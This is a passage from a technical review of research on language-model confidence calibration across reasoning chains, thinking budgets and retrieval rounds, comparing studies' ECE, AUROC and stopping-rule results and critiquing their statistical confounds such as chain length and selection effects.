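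David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found the same selection effect in a larger sample of 1,500 competition math problems, half easy and half hard. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Only 566 chains reached 512 tokens, and most of those that continued past 256 tokens were wrong answers to hard problems. The performance of David's probe on the model's hidden states seemed to decline along the chain, but it stayed nearly constant when David analyzed easy and hard problems separately.

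The direction of Zhao's trend depends on the 1.5 in the formula. Zhao also tried the score without it. At step 0, the mean score was then about 0.50, below the accuracy of 0.63, and ECE was 0.133. By step 7, accuracy had fallen to about 0.50, so this version of the score would have become almost perfectly calibrated.

The accuracy of 63% is also unusual. Zhao's figures for the same model give an accuracy of about 89.5% on the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems. At that accuracy, the model would look underconfident, because its scores can't exceed 0.818.

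Zhao describes the rise in ECE as monotone but reports a rank correlation of only 0.27 between step and ECE, with a p-value of 0.45. The eight values in the table never fall, and their rank correlation with step is 0.99, so the 0.27 must come from other data. A correlation of 0.27 has a p-value of 0.45 with ten points, so Zhao may have included two later steps that very few chains reached.

As a check, Zhao recomputed ECE with groups of equal size, and it rose from 0.195 to 0.357. At step 7, however, this divided only 25 chains into ten groups of two or three. In groups this small, accuracy is often far from confidence by chance, which inflates ECE.

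Zhao reports discrimination for these scores only at step 0, where their rank correlation with correctness was 0.166, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. Without figures for later steps, the study can't show whether discrimination improved. It also doesn't show that calibration worsened within a chain.

### The whole solution and the final answer

Researchers can also combine the probabilities of all the words in a solution. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the mean probability of all tokens in a solution with the mean for the final answer's tokens alone. They tested five models on three sets of math problems, and the whole-solution mean had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations. With geometric means there was one exception, Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP. These are some of the results for the ordinary mean:

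| Model | Problems | Accuracy | ECE, whole solution | ECE, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.622 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 65.0% | 0.253 | 0.304 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM-Hard | 70.1% | 0.266 | 0.298 |

The answer comes last in the solution, and its token probabilities are heavily saturated. For the two Qwen3 models, the answer-only ECE matches the error rate to within 0.001 on all three sets of problems, so the models gave almost every answer a confidence close to 1. Once a model has written out a calculation, the number that follows from it is highly predictable, even if the calculation is wrong.

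The whole-solution score can have a lower ECE without being better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A solution contains many words that the model could have phrased differently, and including them lowers the score. Lowering an overconfident model's scores reduces its ECE. After recalibration by isotonic regression, the difference almost disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, with an ECE of 0.054 for the whole solution and 0.056 for the answer.

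The Brier scores, where lower is better, suggest that the whole solution contains useful information. For the same model and problems, the whole-solution score had a Brier score of 0.131 and the answer-only score had one of 0.167. A constant confidence of 0.824 would get 0.145.

Ma and colleagues also plotted the running mean of token probabilities as Llama-3.1-8B wrote its GSM8K solutions. At first the curves for correct and incorrect solutions overlapped, because many solutions open with the same phrases. Later the mean tended to rise in correct solutions and fall in incorrect ones.

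This is the best sign in any of these studies that discrimination improves during a chain of thought. But a falling score on wrong solutions would make the model less overconfident about them, which doesn't fit the other half of the pattern, that later confidence misstates the odds. The late running mean also includes every earlier word, so it doesn't measure late confidence alone. Ma and colleagues did not report AUROC or ECE for the partial solutions, so we can't tell from the plot how much discrimination or calibration changed.

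### Does token confidence only measure length?

Wrong solutions tend to be longer, so token confidence may partly measure length, as may the probes on LLaDA's hidden states. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this for DeepConf, which uses token probabilities to choose among several chains for the same problem.

At each position, DeepConf averages the negative log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. This average is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 are then very unlikely. DeepConf then averages these values over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest window average as the chain's score. The score can rank chains, but its calibration can't be measured because it isn't a probability.

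Mallappa sampled 16 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for each of 500 math problems. The figures below are within-problem AUROCs, so differences in difficulty between problems can't affect them.

| Ranking | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

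Preferring the shorter chain worked better on MATH-500 and about as well on GSM8K. After Mallappa removed the part of each score that length could predict, neither DeepConf nor ordinary mean confidence ranked the chains better than chance.

The lowest average falls with length partly because a longer chain gives confidence more chances to drift to a low point. Confidence drifts slowly in real chains, so much of the variation remains after averaging over 2,048 tokens. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging would smooth out nearly all of the variation.

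Mallappa confirmed this within single chains. As the measured part of a MATH-500 chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest average fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same chains, which removes the slow drift, the lowest average fell by only 0.15. A longer chain is therefore more likely to fall below a fixed cut-off on this score, even if nothing has gone wrong in the reasoning.

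A weaker signal remained after adjusting for length. Confidence fluctuated more rapidly from token to token in incorrect chains, and a score based on this still had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets of problems. Confidence also dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in correct and incorrect chains, but incorrect chains contained somewhat more of these words.

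The study covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both correct and incorrect chains to compare. DeepConf's developers reported their gains for much larger models and harder problems, where length may matter less. The result still raises a doubt about the curves from Ma and colleagues. A running mean doesn't automatically fall with length as a minimum does, but their curves compare solutions to different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

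### Forcing an answer partway through

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, measured confidence in the final answer directly by interrupting reasoning models each time they wrote "Wait". At each interruption, the researchers added a phrase that made the model state its final answer, and took the mean probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. The model then continued its original reasoning as if it had not been interrupted.

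The models tested were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500, the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each attempt could run to about 32,000 tokens.

In attempts that ended with a correct answer, confidence rose quickly and stayed high, often well before the model stopped reasoning. In attempts that ended with a wrong answer, confidence went up and down, but its average also rose. The gap between the two averages was largest in the early steps and shrank later. The other combinations of models and problems showed the same trend.

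The gap in average confidence between correct and wrong attempts shrinks, whereas it would normally grow if later confidence separated right from wrong better. It is less clear whether calibration gets worse. Rising confidence in wrong attempts adds to overconfidence, but rising confidence in correct attempts brings those scores closer to the actual outcome. Hosseini and colleagues show average confidence at each step but not AUROC or ECE, so we don't know which effect is larger.

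The shrinking gap may also come partly from the selection effect that distorts Zhao's results. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B's correct attempts took about 12,000 tokens on average and its wrong attempts more than 25,000. After many steps, most correct attempts have finished, and the correct ones still running are probably on problems the model found hardest, so their confidence may resemble that of wrong attempts. Comparing the same attempts at, say, 10%, 50% and 90% of their length would show how much of the change happens within an attempt.

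### A stopping rule based on confidence

Hosseini and colleagues used these curves to design CoDE-Stop, a rule that ends the reasoning early when either of two conditions holds.

The first is high confidence in the forced answer. The threshold starts at 0.90 and rises to 0.95 by the second step.

The second condition is a record of unstable confidence, which is meant to catch attempts that are going nowhere. With $c_i$ for the confidence at step $i$, the step counts as unstable if

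$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55$$

The left side is the current confidence plus its latest change. A confidence of 0.70 is acceptable if it has risen from 0.60, because the result is 0.80. If it has fallen from 0.90, the result is 0.50 and the step is unstable. CoDE-Stop then adds up the unstable steps, giving more weight to earlier ones:

$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\left(\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i} + 1\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is unstable and 0 otherwise, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens written by step $i$. An unstable step at token 1,000 contributes 1 to the total at first, and its contribution grows to about 3.1 by token 8,000. The model stops when $D_k$ reaches a threshold. Hosseini and colleagues tuned this threshold on 40 separate competition problems and scaled it to the usual number of steps in each benchmark.

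The table compares CoDE-Stop with full reasoning and with DEER, an earlier method that stops only when confidence is high. Each cell gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks and, in brackets, the average number of tokens per attempt, including tokens spent on forced answers.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% (8,344) | 77.4% (6,294) | 76.9% (5,960) |
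| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% (7,532) | 79.6% (4,684) | 78.1% (4,287) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0% (7,514) | 64.2% (6,292) | 63.3% (5,848) |
| Nemotron-8B | 73.2% (5,729) | 72.0% (4,830) | 71.3% (4,622) |

CoDE-Stop reduced token use by 19% to 43% and accuracy by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. It used fewer tokens than DEER with every model but was always slightly less accurate. Which method is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters to the user.

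The largest loss was on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 54.2%. Accuracy there fell to 56.0% with DEER, which stops only at high confidence. The model must often have been very confident in a wrong answer that more reasoning would have corrected. Early confidence may separate attempts better on average, but it can still be far too high.

Length accounts for part of CoDE-Stop's success, as it did for DeepConf's. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights to sum to one, nearly all the token savings disappeared, because long attempts no longer built up high totals. Adding a 40-step limit to DEER also reduced the tokens wasted on wrong attempts, though CoDE-Stop reduced them further at the same accuracy.

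The instability total also reflects real failures of reasoning. Hosseini and colleagues compared the 50 AIME attempts with the highest totals to the 50 with the lowest. In the high-total attempts, the model was correct much less often, changed its answer far more often and repeated itself more. In one, it wrote "let me check if there" 239 times before it ran out of tokens.

In a further test, weighting early steps more heavily worked better than weighting all steps equally, and weighting late steps more heavily worked worst. This fits the idea that early confidence is more informative, but the test measured how well the whole stopping rule worked, so it is only indirect evidence about the ranking at each step.

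### Answers that change along the way

Zhao also found, using samples instead of probabilities, that instability in the answer is a warning sign. After each step, Zhao had the model continue to a final answer five times and computed the entropy of the five answers. The entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.67 if three give one answer and two give another, and 1.61 if all five differ.

Zhao called a chain monotone if its entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. Monotone chains were right 68.8% of the time, and the others 46.8%. The total fall in entropy from start to finish had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). One likely reason is that on an easy problem all five answers may agree from the start, so entropy starts at zero and can't fall. Such a chain still counts as monotone because its entropy never rises.

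The finding held on the harder MATH-500 problems, where accuracy fell with each additional rise in entropy:

| Rises in entropy | Chains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | 63.7% |
| 1 | 173 | 43.4% |
| 2 | 120 | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 72 | 9.7% |

Longer chains have more opportunities for entropy to rise, so length could again explain this result. In the 300-problem sample, however, adjusting for the number of steps lowered the correlation between monotone entropy and correctness only from 0.200 to 0.179. The size of the effect is less certain, because the accuracy gap was 5 to 14 percentage points, instead of 22, in three more runs with different random seeds.

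This signal also uses many tokens for the accuracy it gives. Keeping only the 73.7% of problems with monotone chains gave an accuracy of 68.8%. When Zhao sampled three complete solutions per problem and kept the same share of problems by how well the solutions agreed, accuracy was 70.6%. The agreement method used about 830 tokens per problem, compared with roughly 1,500 for the entropy method.

### Settling on an answer before the reasoning ends

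Many answers never change during reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced five reasoning models to answer before they began to reason and again after every sentence. The ranges below cover the five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The last column must exclude chains whose answer never changed, since all of their reasoning would otherwise count.

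| Task | Answer never changed | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Math with a numerical answer | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changes in only 32% of cases, averaged over all four tasks and excluding brief changes that the model soon reverses. On the math problems alone, counted the same way, the answer changes in about three quarters of cases, so reasoning clearly affects the answer on problems that need calculation.

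Early settling could help explain why forced-answer confidence rises in wrong attempts. Once an answer has settled, the model may keep writing text that agrees with it. Each new sentence can then make that answer more probable without adding evidence that it is correct.

Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the current answer would be the final one, not whether it was right. Stopping when the probe predicted that the answer was final saved Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens per question on the multiple-choice and math tasks, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

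The difference is large on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert-level questions. Accuracy was 5.2%, yet the forced answer never changed on 39.2% of the questions. So on at least a third of the questions, the model gave the same wrong answer before reasoning, after every sentence and at the end.

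## Longer thinking and the confidence models state

In most experiments that compare a model's stated confidence with the correctness of its answers, longer thinking makes that confidence better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The clearest exceptions are hard factual questions, where extra thinking can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

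When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Longer thinking can therefore lower ECE by making the answers more accurate or the model less confident. ECE can also rise simply because accuracy falls.

### Larger thinking budgets

Some companies let users limit the number of tokens a model spends on thinking. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varied this limit from 0 to 24,576 tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change label statements in their reports as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels from 300 of these statements and had the model guess them.

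Accuracy was 41.7% without thinking and peaked at 45.0% with thinking budgets of 64 to 192 tokens. It fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. To measure overconfidence, Lacombe and colleagues scored the labels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the scientists'. The model's average was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high at 384 tokens. In a second test, on how firmly experts link substances to cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

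This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the model is guessing the scientists' confidence and never states how likely its guess is to be right. An average that is too high means the model rated the evidence for climate statements more highly than the scientists did. It could make that mistake and still, if asked, correctly put its chance of guessing a label at about 40%. With web search, accuracy rose to 88.3%, perhaps partly because a search can find the original sentence with its label attached.

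Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested the confidence that models state in their own answers. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort on several sets of questions. On average, higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, roughly half as much as accuracy.

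On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are very hard for models, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more. Thinking raised the stated confidence here even though it can't supply a fact that a model never learned.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. But accuracy is zero in every confidence group $B_m$ of such a set, so ECE is just mean confidence:

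$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|0 - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = \text{mean confidence}$$

The result means that o3-mini became 7 points more confident in errors it never corrected. This doesn't show that calibration got worse overall, because even a perfectly calibrated model scores badly when measured only on its errors. If such a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.7, 30 of them are wrong, and ECE on those 30 alone is 0.7. On questions a model always gets right, ECE is one minus mean confidence, so the same rise in confidence would lower ECE. Mei and colleagues did not measure AUROC, so it is unclear whether higher effort made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

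In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) proposed that ECE first falls and then rises as a model reasons for longer, because the model commits to an early guess and then writes text that supports it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, with prompts that ranged from asking for a direct answer to asking the model to explore several approaches and check its work.

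| Reasoning | Reported ECE | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 46.1% | 0.493 |
| Light | 0.104 | 73.2% | 0.249 |
| Medium | 0.050 | 65.3% | 0.336 |
| Heavy | 0.015 | 73.9% | 0.245 |

ECE was worst with light reasoning and best with heavy reasoning. This result doesn't fit the proposed curve or show that calibration keeps getting worse.

The ECE figures also can't describe the same answers as the other columns, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in the last column. Judged by that difference, the model was most overconfident with no reasoning and least with heavy reasoning. Its mean confidence stayed between 0.95 and 0.99, so nearly all of the change came from accuracy. Hiremath and Hiremath could score only 42% of the responses, which further weakens the comparison.

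### One chain, cut at several points

Budget experiments compare separate runs, in which the model may give different answers. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, followed single chains of thought instead. They cut each chain at every 10% of its tokens, from 0% to 100%, and each time had the model give an answer and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, because thinking barely changes accuracy on them.

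For reasoning models, ECE fell and AUROC rose as the chain of thought went on. Most of these trends were statistically significant, but Qwen3's ECE trend was not. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA, each additional tenth of the chain lowered ECE by about 0.007 and raised AUROC by about 0.008. Models without training in long reasoning mostly showed no trend, and some got worse.

Yoon and colleagues also edited the finished chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to find out which parts mattered:

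| Chain of thought | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |
| Full | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Full, without hedging words | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Full, without detours and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |

The full chain raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on either set, so most of the fall in ECE came from lower confidence, which is the opposite of drift toward overconfidence. Assuming the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence on NonambigQA fell from about 0.82 to 0.69.

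The third row shows better ranking with worse calibration. After Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", the model stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% for almost every TriviaQA answer. They think that using only two values gave it an advantage in AUROC. But merging values creates ties, which AUROC counts as half, so it helps only if the finer differences ranked answers in the wrong order. The change came from editing the text, not from longer thinking, which suggests that hedging in the chain of thought helps keep the final confidence down.

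Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of finished chains of thought and let the models think for longer than they normally would, but the Brier score did not consistently improve.

Longer chains also tend to end in lower confidence. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that both accuracy and stated confidence were lower for longer chains on science questions, probably because harder questions need longer chains. ECE hardly varied with length up to about 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, it rose modestly for the smaller models, whose confidence did not fall as far as their accuracy.

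Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found the same link between length and confidence on problems with many solutions, such as listing every class timetable that satisfies a set of constraints. Question difficulty could again explain this correlation. But they also compared earlier and later points on the same problems by interrupting the models after different numbers of reflection steps. As reflection continued, the models found more of the valid solutions and stated lower confidence.

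### Models trained to reason

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one gives weaker evidence about drift, because the two have different weights, but it does show whether thinking at length goes with better stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. They report that the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 cases. Their detailed figures support 32, and two of the six models have identical results throughout, so one model's results were probably copied from the other's. The advantage is still very consistent.

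Zeng and colleagues got more mixed results. They compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from the long chains of a stronger reasoning model. In each cell, the ordinary model comes first:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition math) | 9.7% → 65.7% | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 39.4% → 62.6% | 0.411 → 0.217 | 0.603 → 0.798 |
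| SimpleQA (facts) | 5.3% → 7.3% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 35.2% → 36.3% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |

On AIME, ECE fell by 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1, even though the model's mean confidence rose. Again assuming overconfidence throughout, mean confidence went from about 0.85 to 0.90, while accuracy rose much more.

On FreshQA, the reasoning model's confidence ranked answers better than the ordinary model's but was worse calibrated. The 14-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern. However, the gains in AUROC are small, and the ordinary model left 2,492 questions unanswered across the two factual sets, compared with 76 for the reasoning model. Zeng and colleagues measured calibration only on answered questions, so the two models' scores cover different samples.

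On the factual questions that both 32-billion-parameter models answered, accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% for the ordinary model and 17.5% for the reasoning model, but ECE was 0.591 for the ordinary model and 0.640 for the reasoning model. The reasoning model was about 5 points more confident. This is the cleanest evidence of harm to calibration in these studies. Adding reinforcement learning to the reasoning model's training lowered its ECE to 0.600. For the much larger DeepSeek models, the reasoning version was better calibrated on shared questions, with an ECE of 0.317 against 0.496.

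### Confidence before and after solving

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence twice. Each model first saw only the question and estimated its chance of solving it. It then wrote a solution with a chain of thought. Finally, it saw the question with its own answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Kale scored both estimates against the same answer, so accuracy should be equal at both points, and any change in ECE should come from a change in confidence.

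| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
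| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

AUROC rose in five of the six cases, and for Claude on mathematics the rise is far too large to be noise. Before solving, Claude's confidence did not help predict which problems it would get right.

Claude on trivia is the only case where ranking improved and ECE rose, but the rise was just 0.006, well within the margin of error of about 0.023. On logic puzzles, Claude's ranking and ECE both got worse, which is a real failure but a different one from ranking improving while calibration worsens.

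Kale limited outputs to 450 tokens, which is short for a difficult proof or puzzle, so some solutions may have stopped before reaching an answer. In those cases, the second estimate would concern an unfinished solution. Reasoning models often use thousands of tokens, so the experiment tests the effect of having solved a problem more than the effect of long thinking. The margins of error for Claude on mathematics are also wider than expected for 500 answers, so Kale may have scored only some of them.

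The models also tended to become less confident in their wrong answers after solving. Kale sorted 200 wrong answers by type of error and found the highest confidence in those with invented facts. Even for these answers, mean confidence fell from 0.837 before solving to 0.758 afterward, though that was still much too high.

Kale repeated the test in Marathi, an Indian language. Translating the questions changed ECE by about 0.05 at most. On 201 new questions about local events, both models did much worse, but their later estimates were again better. GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.287 and its AUROC rose from 0.521 to 0.579. Claude improved by similar amounts.

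### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between models. Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it for a new confidence in the original answer. When they told the copy to look for flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled.

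Task difficulty also matters. Yoon et al. and Zeng et al. both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with the same ordinary model on factual questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated on TriviaQA, where it answered 73% correctly, and worse on SimpleQA, where it answered 7% correctly. Thinking may help a model assess its answer when it has partly learned a fact, because it can compare candidates, but it has little to compare when it hasn't learned the fact at all.

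Guan and colleagues, like Lacombe and colleagues, measured confidence against something other than correctness. They used recall, the share of all valid solutions that the model found. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to list every subset of a set of numbers that adds up to a given total. Its recall was 21% and its ECE was 68%, which implies a mean confidence of about 90%. But 86% of the subsets it listed were correct. So its confidence was far too high as an estimate of the share of solutions it had found, but about right as an estimate of whether a listed solution was valid.

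The way researchers ask for confidence can reverse a result. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead of one of ten levels, three of the four reasoning models tested on NonambigQA had a better AUROC but a higher ECE than their ordinary counterparts. The difference in ECE was negligible for two of the three, but GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.306 against its counterpart's 0.217, with an AUROC of 0.784 against 0.702. Mean confidence was nearly the same for both models (about 0.88 and 0.87), so almost all of the extra ECE came from GLM-Z1's lower accuracy (57.2% against 65.0%).

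Token confidence may also behave differently from stated confidence. Hosseini and colleagues interrupted chains much as Yoon and colleagues did, but measured the probability of the answer's tokens, which rose even in attempts that ended wrong. The two groups used different models and mostly different kinds of question, so the type of confidence measured is only one possible reason their results differ.

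### Training separate estimates with CALIBER

To separate some of these factors, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (*CALIBER*, 2026) trained the same two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state confidence at different points and against different targets. Their own method, also called CALIBER, has the model state one confidence before thinking and another after answering.

The training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes $N$ solutions to each problem, and $c_i$ is 1 if solution $i$ is correct and 0 if not. The two confidences have different targets:

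$$t^{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j, \qquad t_i^{\text{after}} = c_i$$

For each confidence $p$ with target $t$, the model receives a reward of $1-(p-t)^2$. It also receives rewards for a correct answer and for following the required format.

Suppose a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts. Before it starts thinking, nothing shows whether a given attempt will succeed, so the best confidence estimate is the success rate, 0.75. Afterward, the estimate applies to a particular solution, so the target is 1 for each of the six correct solutions and 0 for each of the two wrong ones.

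Using the success rate as the later target would do real damage. The two wrong solutions would also have a target of 0.75, and the model would lose reward for lowering its confidence after spotting a mistake. The opposite mismatch is milder. Let $\pi$ be the model's chance of solving the problem. If it states $p$ before thinking, the expected squared error against individual outcomes is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-c)^2\bigr] = (p-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)$$

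This is lowest at $p=\pi$, so training on individual outcomes also teaches the model to state its success rate, but with more noise. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves this more generally, for any mixture of the two targets and any strictly proper score.

The table gives results on math problems held out from training. The first three methods are simplified or standard versions of earlier methods, and each produces a single confidence. For CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues scored the later confidence.

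| Method | When stated | Target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA-lite | Before | Success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| COREA-lite | After | Success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| RLCR | After | This answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | Both | One of each | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE at both sizes. At 7 billion parameters, it also had the best AUROC, and its ECE was less than half the 0.059 of the best method with a single confidence, which is not in the table. Accuracy was about a point lower than after ordinary training for correct answers. The figures are somewhat optimistic for every method, because the researchers used results on these same problems to choose which version of each model to report.

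CoCA-lite and COREA-lite have the same target and differ mainly in when the model states its confidence, which is before thinking in CoCA-lite and after thinking in COREA-lite. At both model sizes, the later confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones much better and had a better Brier score, but its ECE was slightly higher. This fairly controlled comparison therefore shows both better separation and worse calibration. However, the low ECE of the early confidence means very little. The 30-billion-parameter CoCA-lite model was right 82.8% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.508, so it probably stated nearly the same confidence, close to that accuracy, for every problem.

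The pattern disappeared on questions unlike the training problems. On GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the later confidence had a lower ECE than the earlier one in five of six comparisons and the same ECE in the sixth. The gap was often large. On GPQA, for example, the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter models fell from 0.387 before thinking to 0.218 after it.

Finlay and colleagues also trained models with CALIBER's two targets swapped. On the held-out math problems, the swapped 7-billion-parameter model had slightly lower ECE (0.024 against 0.028) and AUROC (0.790 against 0.806) than CALIBER. On the other three question sets, CALIBER had the lower ECE at both model sizes. The difference was largest for the 7-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA, where ECE was 0.296 with CALIBER and 0.529 with the swapped targets. An ECE of 0.296 is still poor for a model that answered only 5% of the questions correctly.

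CALIBER first trains only the earlier confidence, for 400 of the 500 training steps in the smaller model. Without this stage, the earlier estimates collapsed to a few values and never recovered. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a similar problem with confidence stated after thinking. Before confidence training, three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning then lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not raise its AUROC.

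This is because a model trained this way learns only from the confidence values it states. If it states 0.3 once in a thousand answers, it gets almost no chance to learn when 0.3 is right. It can still reduce its average overconfidence by switching from one common value to another, such as from 0.95 to 0.90, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training first on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale improved both calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement learning methods tested.

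CALIBER's two estimates also show how confidence changes within a single output. On the three question sets outside mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was correct and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. The gap in average confidence between correct and wrong answers widened by almost 9 points, which suggests that the later estimate is better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues report ECE only for the later estimate, so it is unclear whether calibration also improved.

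## Confidence across retrieval rounds and conversation turns

When a model searches for documents or talks with a user, new text enters the context between confidence readings and can change both the answer and the confidence. A retrieved passage may supply a missing fact, and a user may talk the model out of a correct answer.

In the most controlled retrieval study, stated confidence became better calibrated as the model received evidence. In studies of conversation, pressure from a user usually made calibration worse. No study of either kind has shown confidence getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones while its calibration got worse.

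### Replaying the same retrieval rounds

In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) measured the confidence that Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B stated before retrieval and after each of three retrieval rounds. The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets that require combining facts from several passages.

For each question, Chhikara alternated passages that contain the evidence with similar passages that don't, and divided them into three batches. The model gave an answer and its confidence in that answer before seeing any passages and again after each batch.

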